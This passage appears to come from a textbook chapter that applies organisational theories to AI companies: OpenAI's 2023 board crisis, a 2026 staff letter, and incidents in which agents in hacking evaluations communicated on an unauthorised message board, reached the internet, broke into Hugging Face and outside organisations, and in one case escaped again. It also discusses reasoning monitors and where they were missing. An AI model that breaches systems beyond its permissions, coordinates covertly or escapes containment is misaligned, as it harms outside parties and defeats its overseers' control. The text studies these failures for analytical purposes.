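Agency theory, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in 1976, is about agents, people who act on behalf of others and often have different interests and better information. In the earlier release-or-delay example, suppose the board gives an accident a weight of 2,000 and the chief executive gives it 1,000. If the probability of an accident is 4%, the chief executive prefers release (60 to 50), while the board would prefer delay (30 to 20). If she tells the board that the probability is 2%, the board also values release at 60 and delay at 50, and approves the release. An analyst should ask who was supposed to act for whom, what the agent could hide, and whether anyone could check the agent's claims or remove her.

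### OpenAI's board crisis, day by day

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

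Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters. He testified that he had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which became possible after several directors left. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her. She said the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not any one act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

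Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. He did not send it to Altman, because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

- **Thursday 16 November.** Four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.
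- **Friday 17 November.** In an account posted that evening, Brockman wrote that Sutskever told Altman of his dismissal on a video call at noon. The board removed Brockman as a director minutes later, and he resigned from the company that day. The board's public statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid".
- **Saturday 18 November.** Executives and investors pressed for Altman's return. The board also heard a proposal for a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and testified that the other directors were much more supportive. Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering". The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. Meanwhile, Microsoft needed only 24 hours from the firing to complete the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and their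 staff, according to The American Bazaar.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman negotiated over his return. He texted Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected an arrangement that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.
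- **Monday 20 November.** Staff began signing a letter that threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and posted that he regretted his part in the board's actions. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

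Reports from the time show how unsettled the outcome was. On Monday, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". Nadella's announcement supported this claim, but the claim was out of date within two days.

Even text messages can be hard to date. Field puts one exchange at about 2.30am on Monday. In it, Murati wrote that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place "tonight", but by 2.30am in California, Nadella had already responded publicly to Shear's appointment. The timestamp may therefore be in another time zone, which would place the exchange on Sunday evening.

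It isn't clear that the dismissal was a safety decision. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether the board was really overseeing the business when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and according to OpenAI's summary of the firm's findings, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be true if the directors had no particular dangerous model in mind but thought they couldn't oversee a chief executive they didn't trust. The dismissal would then have been about who would make later safety decisions.

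### Who had power over the outcome

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and only the board could reinstate him. But it could not make employees work for his successor, Shear. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. An employee would leave if she expected to lose more by staying than by moving, so Microsoft could change her decision by making the move easier, even though it had no vote. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares might have fallen through if the company collapsed.

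Microsoft was powerful, but it also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that the partnership had meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. He worried that Altman or his team might join Google or start a competitor, according to Redmond Magazine (2026). Nadella also objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director. That is good evidence that he had access to the people choosing the board, but to call it influence we would need to know whether they already favoured her when he suggested her.

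The four directors who dismissed Altman controlled the agenda at first. They could prepare the decision in private, and the other two directors learned of it too late to object. By Sunday, control of the agenda had passed to Altman and Nadella, whose cooperation the company needed. They could reject proposals, although neither had a vote.

Agency theory helps explain why the directors acted so secretly. Toner testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) presented this as part of a broader pattern of secrecy. Because the directors depended on Altman for information about himself, they had to find another source. But Murati, who became one, had interests of her own, and Sutskever testified that he did not check much of what she told him with the people involved.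 He later said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

Murati's conduct does not fit neatly into any of the three theories. She had supplied evidence against Altman, yet she publicly supported his return and led the staff letter. Toner testified that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that "she was the wind". Toner may be biased, since her plan failed partly because Murati did not defend it. Murati testified that her complaints were entirely about management, so she may never have wanted Altman fired.

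### What the unitary account misses

An analyst who treats OpenAI as one actor has to explain why it dismissed its chief executive on Friday and agreed to take him back on Tuesday. The simplest answer is that it learned over the weekend that most of its staff would leave. This may have changed Sutskever's mind. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he said he signed their letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

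But one director's change of mind was not enough to reinstate Altman. The other three remaining directors had not signed the letter, and a majority required at least two of them. Some directors may also have cared less than the staff about whether the company survived. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

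The outcome looks like a bargain. Altman got his job back and accepted an investigation, but neither he nor Brockman returned to the board at once, and D'Angelo kept his seat even though the staff had demanded that every director resign. A single actor that had decided it was wrong to fire Altman would have had little reason to accept this mixture of terms. Treating the company as one actor also leaves out the merger proposal, which most of the directors seem to have taken seriously and most of the staff might have rejected.

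There is no evidence of a voting cycle, however. People with different rankings gained and lost power, which is enough to explain the reversal.

The unitary account works much better for Microsoft. The company wanted to protect its investment and its access to OpenAI's technology. It prepared to hire OpenAI's staff while supporting Altman's return, and either result would have served those aims. The account is also a reasonable first answer to broader questions, such as why OpenAI continued to sell increasingly capable models in 2024. OpenAI's staff, investors and returning chief executive all supported that strategy, so the details of one weekend add little to the explanation.

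### Control of OpenAI since the crisis

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a reorganisation that kept the nonprofit in charge of a new for-profit company, and Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, as People Matters reported. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a model's release.

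On paper, the nonprofit still has the power it used in 2023. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk's lawyer disputed that the nonprofit's board controls the business in practice, according to California Insider. Nadella acknowledged not knowing of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. This is weak evidence about how the nonprofit worked, but a board without its own staff would have to rely on the company for most of its information. Almost all of the nonprofit's directors also joined the for-profit's board under the new structure, so they would be overseeing decisions they had helped to make.

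A threat to leave might work differently now. In 2023 one company could offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff, but by July 2026 LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 people as OpenAI employees. OpenAI also depends less on Microsoft, because their revised agreement lets it sell its products through any cloud provider. An analyst of a new crisis should therefore ask who could leave and where they could go, rather than assume the staff would win again.

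### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. A day later there were more than 1,200, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

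The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and an estimate of how many employees at the largest companies had signed by that evening:

| Company | Share of employees who had signed | Signatories | Employees listed on LinkedIn, rounded |
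|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

LinkedIn gives a rough count of a company's employees, and the shares don't reflect the signatories' importance. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed, as did Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic.

The 2026 letter put much less pressure on employers than the staff letter of 2023. In 2023, almost all the staff signed, made a demand that the board could meet, and threatened to leave. The 2026 signatories addressed their request to a government and made no threat. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter without giving up any revenue. When a chief executive signs alongside his staff, an outsider can't easily tell whether they are pressing him, he is using their support to press the government, or they all agree.

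In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) responds to suspicions of ulterior motives. He writes that he signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. His account is some evidence about the people he knows, but a company can endorse a letter for commercial reasons even when its employees are sincere.

The signatories did not all want the same thing. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he knew a plan was necessary but did not know whether a slowdown would be. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. In a later post, Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than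 today's. As in Cyert and March's coalition, vague wording let people with different aims agree. An analyst therefore can't infer from the number of signatures how many employees would support a particular pause, or resign if their company refused one.

The letter also cannot have caused OpenAI's pause in training, which was already under way, though it may have made later pauses easier. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the pause, and that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had the highest share of signatories and later put off its next model, as we would expect if staff influenced the company. But worried people may choose to work at Anthropic, and its chief executive was worried too, so the company might have delayed the model anyway. Better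 evidence of staff influence would be messages showing that managers expected resignations, or a decision that changed after employees objected.

Staff sometimes ask their own employers to give something up. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees urged the two companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Such a request is a clearer test of staff influence, because the companies could lose government contracts by agreeing to it.

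Analysts shouldn't assume that employees' ethical objections explain why a company gives up a project. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed academic and other writing on why organisations stop building or using AI systems, then examined real cases. They listed employee resistance as one of many reasons, along with cost, poor performance, legal risk and lack of support from leaders. They found that organisations often gave up systems for reasons unrelated to ethics.

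### When one actor is good enough

Bendor and Hammond object that Allison's bargaining model includes too much. If jobs, personalities, skills, alliances, rules and deadlines can all affect the outcome, an analyst can find some combination to fit any decision. Allison also does not specify how these factors combine, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove the model wrong. One of its clearer claims, that people's positions shape what they want, has failed at least one test. In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994), Edward Rhodes found that the US Navy's budget priorities mostly did not depend on which branch of the navy its chief came from.

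Critics also argue that Allison underestimates hierarchy. Stephen Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, pointed out that a US president chooses the senior officials, decides which of them to listen to, and can overrule them. A dominant chief executive has similar powers. If the chief executive in the voting example belongs to the commercial bloc and can decide alone, the company will release the model whatever the order of any vote, so an analyst needs to know only her ranking of the options.

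One reply is that the model can be made precise. In the voting example, we specified the blocs, their rankings and the rules before working out the result, so a different result would have shown we had something wrong. In similar work in 1986, Hammond himself showed that changing who reports to whom can change an organisation's decisions even if nobody's preferences change. A manager who receives only one recommendation from each department never sees the options the departments rejected.

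Analysts also need evidence that a leader is dominant. Altman looked dominant until four directors removed him on 17 November 2023. Four days later, he had prevailed over the board, even though it had full legal authority over him. He had power because employees and a partner were willing to follow him, so an analyst who looked only at his preferences would miss why he won.

Examining every faction takes time, though, and requires evidence that outsiders seldom have. Several signs suggest that treating the company as one actor will be accurate enough:

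- Everyone who could block the decision ranked the main options in the same way.
- One person could decide alone, and had overruled colleagues on similar questions before.
- The company made the same choice when different people attended the meeting or considered the options in a different order.
- The losers, if there were any, did not resign, leak documents or try to reverse the decision.
- The analyst wants to explain the general direction of the decision and not its exact terms.

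It is reasonable to treat OpenAI's halt in September 2026 as the decision of a single actor. The halt began within five days of the escape, which left little time for bargaining, and the gap in network restrictions may be enough to explain its breadth. If minutes showed that product managers had won an exemption for weaker models, that would be a reason to examine the company's internal politics, because the scope of the halt would then depend partly on who took part in the decision.

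## Checking whether routines produced the result

Much of what a large organisation does follows from procedures that nobody reconsidered at the time, so there may be no motive or meeting minutes for an analyst to find. If a company runs a dangerous test without monitoring it, its managers may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or its staff may have run the test the way they always had.

### Stopping at good enough

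From the 1940s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot compare every option, because they have limited time, information and ability to calculate. He called this bounded rationality. People instead set a minimum standard, consider options one at a time, and choose the first that meets it.

Suppose engineers have to fix a flaw in a test environment and will accept any fix they rate at 70 or more out of 100. They would give 72 to patching the flaw, 85 to rebuilding the environment and 90 to stopping all tests until outsiders have reviewed it. All three are acceptable, so the engineers choose whichever they consider first and never assess the other two. The same standard and ratings could lead them to patch the flaw or to stop all tests. An analyst therefore needs to know which option they considered first and the minimum rating they would accept.

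Economists reply that stopping early can be rational when searching takes a lot of time or money. The two accounts differ when the stakes rise. If an accident would be ten times as bad and considering another option takes no more time or money than before, a rational searcher should look further, whereas Simon's engineers will still take the patch unless someone raises their standard.

Cyert and March found that firms search for solutions mainly when a problem appears. The search starts close to the symptom and to what the firm already does, and widens only if this fails. A patch is therefore likely to be the first option a firm considers.

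Allison's routines model applies similar ideas to governments. Leaders can decide which routine to start, but they have much less control over how an organisation carries it out. The best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it does today. In Cuba in 1962, Soviet crews built missile sites in the same layout they used at home and did not camouflage them, which helped American analysts identify them. A single rational actor trying to keep the missiles secret would have camouflaged the sites. Bendor and Hammond objected that Allison treats routines mainly as constraints, when routines also let organisations do complicated things that no individual could manage.

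### Three theories of accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations that use dangerous technology have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their staff report small errors, train constantly and back one another up. On a carrier's deck, even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations.

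Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had first seen damage to the rubber seals in a booster rocket in 1981. The design allowed for none, but they investigated and recorded reasons for tolerating it, and the next flight came back safely. Each time they accepted some damage, it became easier to do so again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, not knowingly gambled to keep to their schedule, as many people believed.

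| Theory | Before an incident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Small failures combine, and the warnings make sense only in hindsight | The organisation adds safeguards, but accidents continue |
| High reliability | Staff stop reporting errors or halting work as they should | The organisation learns, and similar accidents become rarer |
| Normalisation of deviance | Staff see an anomaly repeatedly and record reasons for accepting it | Outsiders are shocked by what insiders thought normal, and the pattern returns unless procedures change |

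Perrow and the Berkeley group disagree most about backup safeguards. Suppose each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail only 1% of the time. But if a flaw in something they share disables both 5% of the time, and each still fails 10% of the time overall, both fail about 5.3% of the time. With a third safeguard that has the same weakness, all three still fail 5.0% of the time. Perrow adds that extra safeguards make a system more complex. The Berkeley group answers that well-run organisations keep their safeguards independent and check them.

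Perrow and the Berkeley group also disagree about authority. Perrow argued that complex systems need staff who improvise, that tightly coupled systems need staff who follow central instructions exactly, and that no organisation can do both well. The Berkeley group thought aircraft carriers did both, by switching between a strict hierarchy and deference to whoever knew most.

Both theories are hard to disprove, because Perrow can attribute a good safety record to luck and the Berkeley group can attribute an accident to a lapse. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the theories using near-accidents with US nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow.

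### The Hugging Face incident

On 26 August, OpenAI published two accounts of the July 2026 attack. The table uses organisational facts from the longer one, a technical report. The evaluation involved was ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which the agents should have been isolated from one another and the internet.

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Unclear |
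| 27 June | On-call security staff | An alert led them to the evaluation and the message board | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it by the next day |
| 7 July | Unclear | Responders had closed the known weaknesses | Resumed cyber evaluations |
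| 19 July | Security staff | A new alert showed unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents three days later.

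OpenAI relied heavily on isolation to keep the evaluation safe. It had tested the environment, and had deliberately left off the safeguards that protect its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate how effective the monitors are, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation.

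The security tool raised the alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff identified the message board, so we cannot explain why the run continued after that date by saying that detection failed or that nobody understood the alarm. According to OpenAI, the board's existence was still "not apparent" eight days later to the leaders responsible for incident response. The warning from May had not reached them either.

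It is harder to say who was responsible. OpenAI mentions teams and roles but doesn't name anyone. It wrote that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping the run, whereas Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they determined that it did not need to stop. If they only gave advice, someone else made the decision, or nobody did. OpenAI also judged itself differently in its two accounts. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have".

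The repair of 5 and 6 July closely fits Cyert and March's findings. The symptom was a broken software service, so the responders fixed it, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. A patched, working service was apparently good enough for cyber evaluations to resume. The search widened only after 20 July to include how OpenAI trained its models, what it monitored and who could stop a run.

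Perrow's theory fits less well. Several failures did combine, and a shared service connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. But the system was not tightly coupled for its operators. They had two weeks between the June alert and the first break-in, and stopping a test would have hurt nobody.

The advice of 27 June is the best candidate for normalisation of deviance, because staff saw a violation and let it continue. But this was a single judgement, whereas Vaughan found years of recorded acceptance at NASA. The leaders did not know about the message board, so they could not have grown used to it. To show that staff had come to accept such violations as normal, an analyst would need the on-call staff's written reasons, especially any remark that earlier episodes had been harmless.

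High-reliability research describes more precisely what was missing: staff who passed on small warnings, and a habit of stopping first and investigating afterwards. OpenAI's reforms target much the same gaps. The company promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It also began requiring monitoring of reasoning in tool-using tests of its stronger models, and was building tools to halt evaluations across the company.

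An early test of these reforms came in September, when a model escaped again. Staff knew within minutes, a great improvement on May and June that supports the high-reliability view. But the automatic shutdown failed, as Perrow might have expected of an extra safeguard.

Outsiders have not confirmed this organisational history. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which began after the last warning. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, wrote that their remit also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

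Their work adds one fact about the organisation: OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, while earlier batches were already misusing the system. METR has since called for independent investigations in which researchers can interview staff, according to The Decoder. Interviews could show why the June warning went no further.

### One contractor, several breaches

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular, gave them access. Neither company noticed at the time.

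OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later. By the following day, Anthropic had found all three incidents, although the earliest dated from April. But finding the breaches earlier may not have been easy. They occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, so someone reading 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI also got into outside organisations' systems during tests with Irregular. Irregular's engineers had invented a company for one test scenario, and its name matched a real internet domain. CTech reported that Irregular attributed this to human error. Irregular argued that the disclosures concerned a single scenario and were not really separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, told The Record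 that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular's argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that its three incidents each involved a different scenario.

The three companies had such similar breaches because they shared a contractor. An analyst looking for the effects of competition should not count these breaches as three independent cases, because one mistake by the contractor could have caused all of them even if the companies had been under no pressure.

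The contractor's mistake does not explain why its customers failed to catch it. Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs during the tests. Each may have relied on the other to do so, which would have left less protection than if only one side had been responsible.

Shared procedures explain more of what these cases have in common with the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own environment. In all of them, the companies switched off the usual safeguards to measure what a model could do, and no one was watching the model closely enough to stop it. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. That assumption was reasonable when models could do little outside the test, but the companies kept the procedure after models could do more.

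The technical failures differed, and ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the disclosures as one repeated failure. It adds a case from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, whose model found test answers online because its list of permitted sites was too broad. Irregular responded to its own mistake by cutting off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them. This would have prevented the breaches in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's models were already not allowed to browse the internet freely.

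### Why companies publish similar safety frameworks

Companies can have the same procedures because they copy one another. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organisations in the same field become so alike, which they called institutional isomorphism. They attributed it to pressure from laws and powerful partners, imitation when nobody knows what works, and professionals who share the same training. An organisation can gain legitimacy by adopting a common practice even if the practice does not make it work better.

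In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a related process called decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy to satisfy outsiders while its staff carry on much as before.

Frontier safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will handle severe risks from their models, are a good test of both ideas. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks covered accountability and future updates. Nine set out conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, which would usually be more expensive. We would expect this pattern if companies copied the cheaper parts most readily.

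Companies may have had reasons other than imitation for adopting similar policies. Several published their frameworks in February 2025, just before the deadline they had accepted in Seoul, so they may have been keeping a promise to governments. California and the European Union have since given frameworks a legal role. Companies may also have written similar policies because they feared the same dangers. An analyst trying to show that a company was copying would look for drafts that cite rivals' policies as a reason to include something, or for borrowed rules that make little sense for the company's own models.

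*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. If one company scores 80 and 20 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20 and 60, their averages are 50 and 40, but the ceiling is 70.

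| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies copied the idea of having a framework much more thoroughly than they copied one another's best commitments. The gap is largest in governance, where other industries have offered models for decades. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Lack of know-how is a more plausible excuse for weak risk analysis, since researchers are still working out how to analyze risks from AI.

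Stelling and colleagues caution that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that documents may not reflect what companies do. Several of them worked at SaferAI, and one, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk management approach they based the criteria on. A company that disagreed with this approach could manage risk well and still score badly.

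The scores also cannot show decoupling, which is a gap between policy and practice, because a low score reflects a gap between a policy and an ideal. A company may even find a vague framework easier to follow, because phrases such as "may consider" commit it to so little.

The Hugging Face incident provides better evidence. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and afterwards it promised to strengthen both the plan and "how we put it into practice". The quoted phrase sounds like an admission of decoupling, but OpenAI also wrote that the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so the staff may have followed a plan that did not cover it. An analyst would need the version in force on 27 June. The staff departed from the plan if it required them to escalate an unauthorised message board, but the fault was in the plan if it did not cover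 such behaviour.

### Telling a routine from a choice

Three signs suggest that a routine produced a result:

- Nobody recorded an alternative. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says it found this during its investigation. If no earlier document mentions removing those tasks, staff probably kept them out of habit.
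- No senior person decided. If on-call staff dealt with an alert under standing instructions, the instructions explain more than the chief executive's preferences do.
- Staff responded in the same way to different problems. The responders of 5 July might have patched, rebuilt and restarted the service after a human intrusion or an ordinary crash. If records of earlier incidents show the same sequence, we do not need a special motive to explain why they restarted the tests so soon.

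None of these signs is conclusive, because records are often incomplete. A routine can also shape a result when the signs are absent. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, and senior managers there overruled them. Although the engineers had proposed an alternative and senior managers had made the decision, Vaughan traced the result largely to rules about what counted as adequate evidence.

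One incident can involve both routines and choices. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff at least considered stopping the run, so continuing was partly a choice, even if junior staff made it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, which was certainly a choice. Running evaluations without reasoning monitors looks more like a routine, though someone must once have decided where to install the monitors. An analyst should find out when that happened and how capable the models were then. A decision that was sensible for weaker models may have stayed in force only because nobody had the job of reviewing it.

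## Explaining a government's decision

A company can delay a model by telling its own staff to stop, but a government usually has to make someone else act. The official who wants a rule may lack the authority to impose it. In the United States, Congress passes laws, the president directs federal agencies, courts can block either, and states pass their own laws. A president can order an agency to test AI models, but cannot require a company to hand one over unless a statute gives the government that power.

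Voters can also replace a leader on a known date, so a decision may depend on how close the election is. Agencies' missions predate AI, and each agency tends to treat AI as a new case of the problem it already handles. Officials depend on the companies they oversee, which own the models and employ many of the people who understand them. An analyst still has to examine resources, preferences, beliefs and information, but for several bodies at once, and find out which of them could block the decision.

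### Agencies, interest groups and capture

Bureaucratic politics applies Allison's bargaining model to agencies, which compete over budgets and jurisdiction as well as policy. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order on reviewing frontier models that gave the Treasury a leading role. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that this caused surprise, because safety reviews usually fall to the federal cybersecurity agency and the standards institute. The order that President Trump signed in June let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decide which models to include. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The choice of agency can matter as much as the wording of the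 order. The NSA would probably select models that are good at hacking, and might ignore one that gives dangerous advice to teenagers.

Parts of the same department can act at odds with each other. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic's models from military work, but the NSA, which belongs to his department, kept working with the company. Legislators also act to protect their own jurisdictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI for this reason. Their opposition to the panel is weak evidence of how strict they want AI rules to be.

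The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $100 million and benefit each of 100 million people by $10. The rule's total benefit would be $1 billion and its total cost $500 million. But each company would gain from spending anything up to $100 million to defeat it, while nobody else would have reason to spend more than $10 defending it.

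Capture is a stronger claim than influence. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed that an analyst must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused this shift. A rule that companies like may meet none of these conditions, since a cheap and effective rule would please both companies and the public. Officials may also follow a company's technical advice because it is right.

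### A leader with two audiences

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game that a leader plays at two tables. The leader bargains with a foreign government at one table, and at the other with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who can block a deal. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the deals that a domestic audience would accept.

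Suppose two countries are negotiating AI safety rules, and we rate each possible deal from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest imaginable). One country's leader wants a 4. The leader's legislature will accept 5 or less, and the other country will accept 3 or more, so any deal from 3 to 5 is possible. Then companies lobby the legislature, and it will now accept only 2 or less. No deal is possible anymore, although the leader still wants a 4 and the other country would accept it. An observer who saw only the failed talks might wrongly conclude that one of the negotiators had never wanted a deal.

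The voting rule affects how hard the lobbyists have to work. Suppose there are five legislators, and the strictest deals they would accept are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

| Votes needed | Strictest deal that passes | Legislators the lobbyists must bring down to 2 to lower the ceiling to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1 |

A US treaty requires approval by two-thirds of the Senate, which gives presidents a reason to prefer agreements they can make alone. But the next president can cancel such an agreement without the Senate, and a country that foresees this may offer less in return.

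A difficult legislature can also help a leader negotiate. Suppose the partner would like 8 but would settle for 3. If the leader's legislature will approve nothing stricter than 3.5, the leader can credibly refuse anything above that. Leaders therefore have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, so an analyst should count votes rather than rely on what a leader says.

In Putnam's model, a leader can also refuse a deal that both audiences would accept. If an election raises the legislature's ceiling to 6 but the president will sign nothing above 1, a deal with this partner is still impossible. The US side of the dialogue with China may be closer to this case, because Trump himself opposes global rules on AI.

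### US federal policy in 2026

| Date | What happened | Did it bind companies? |
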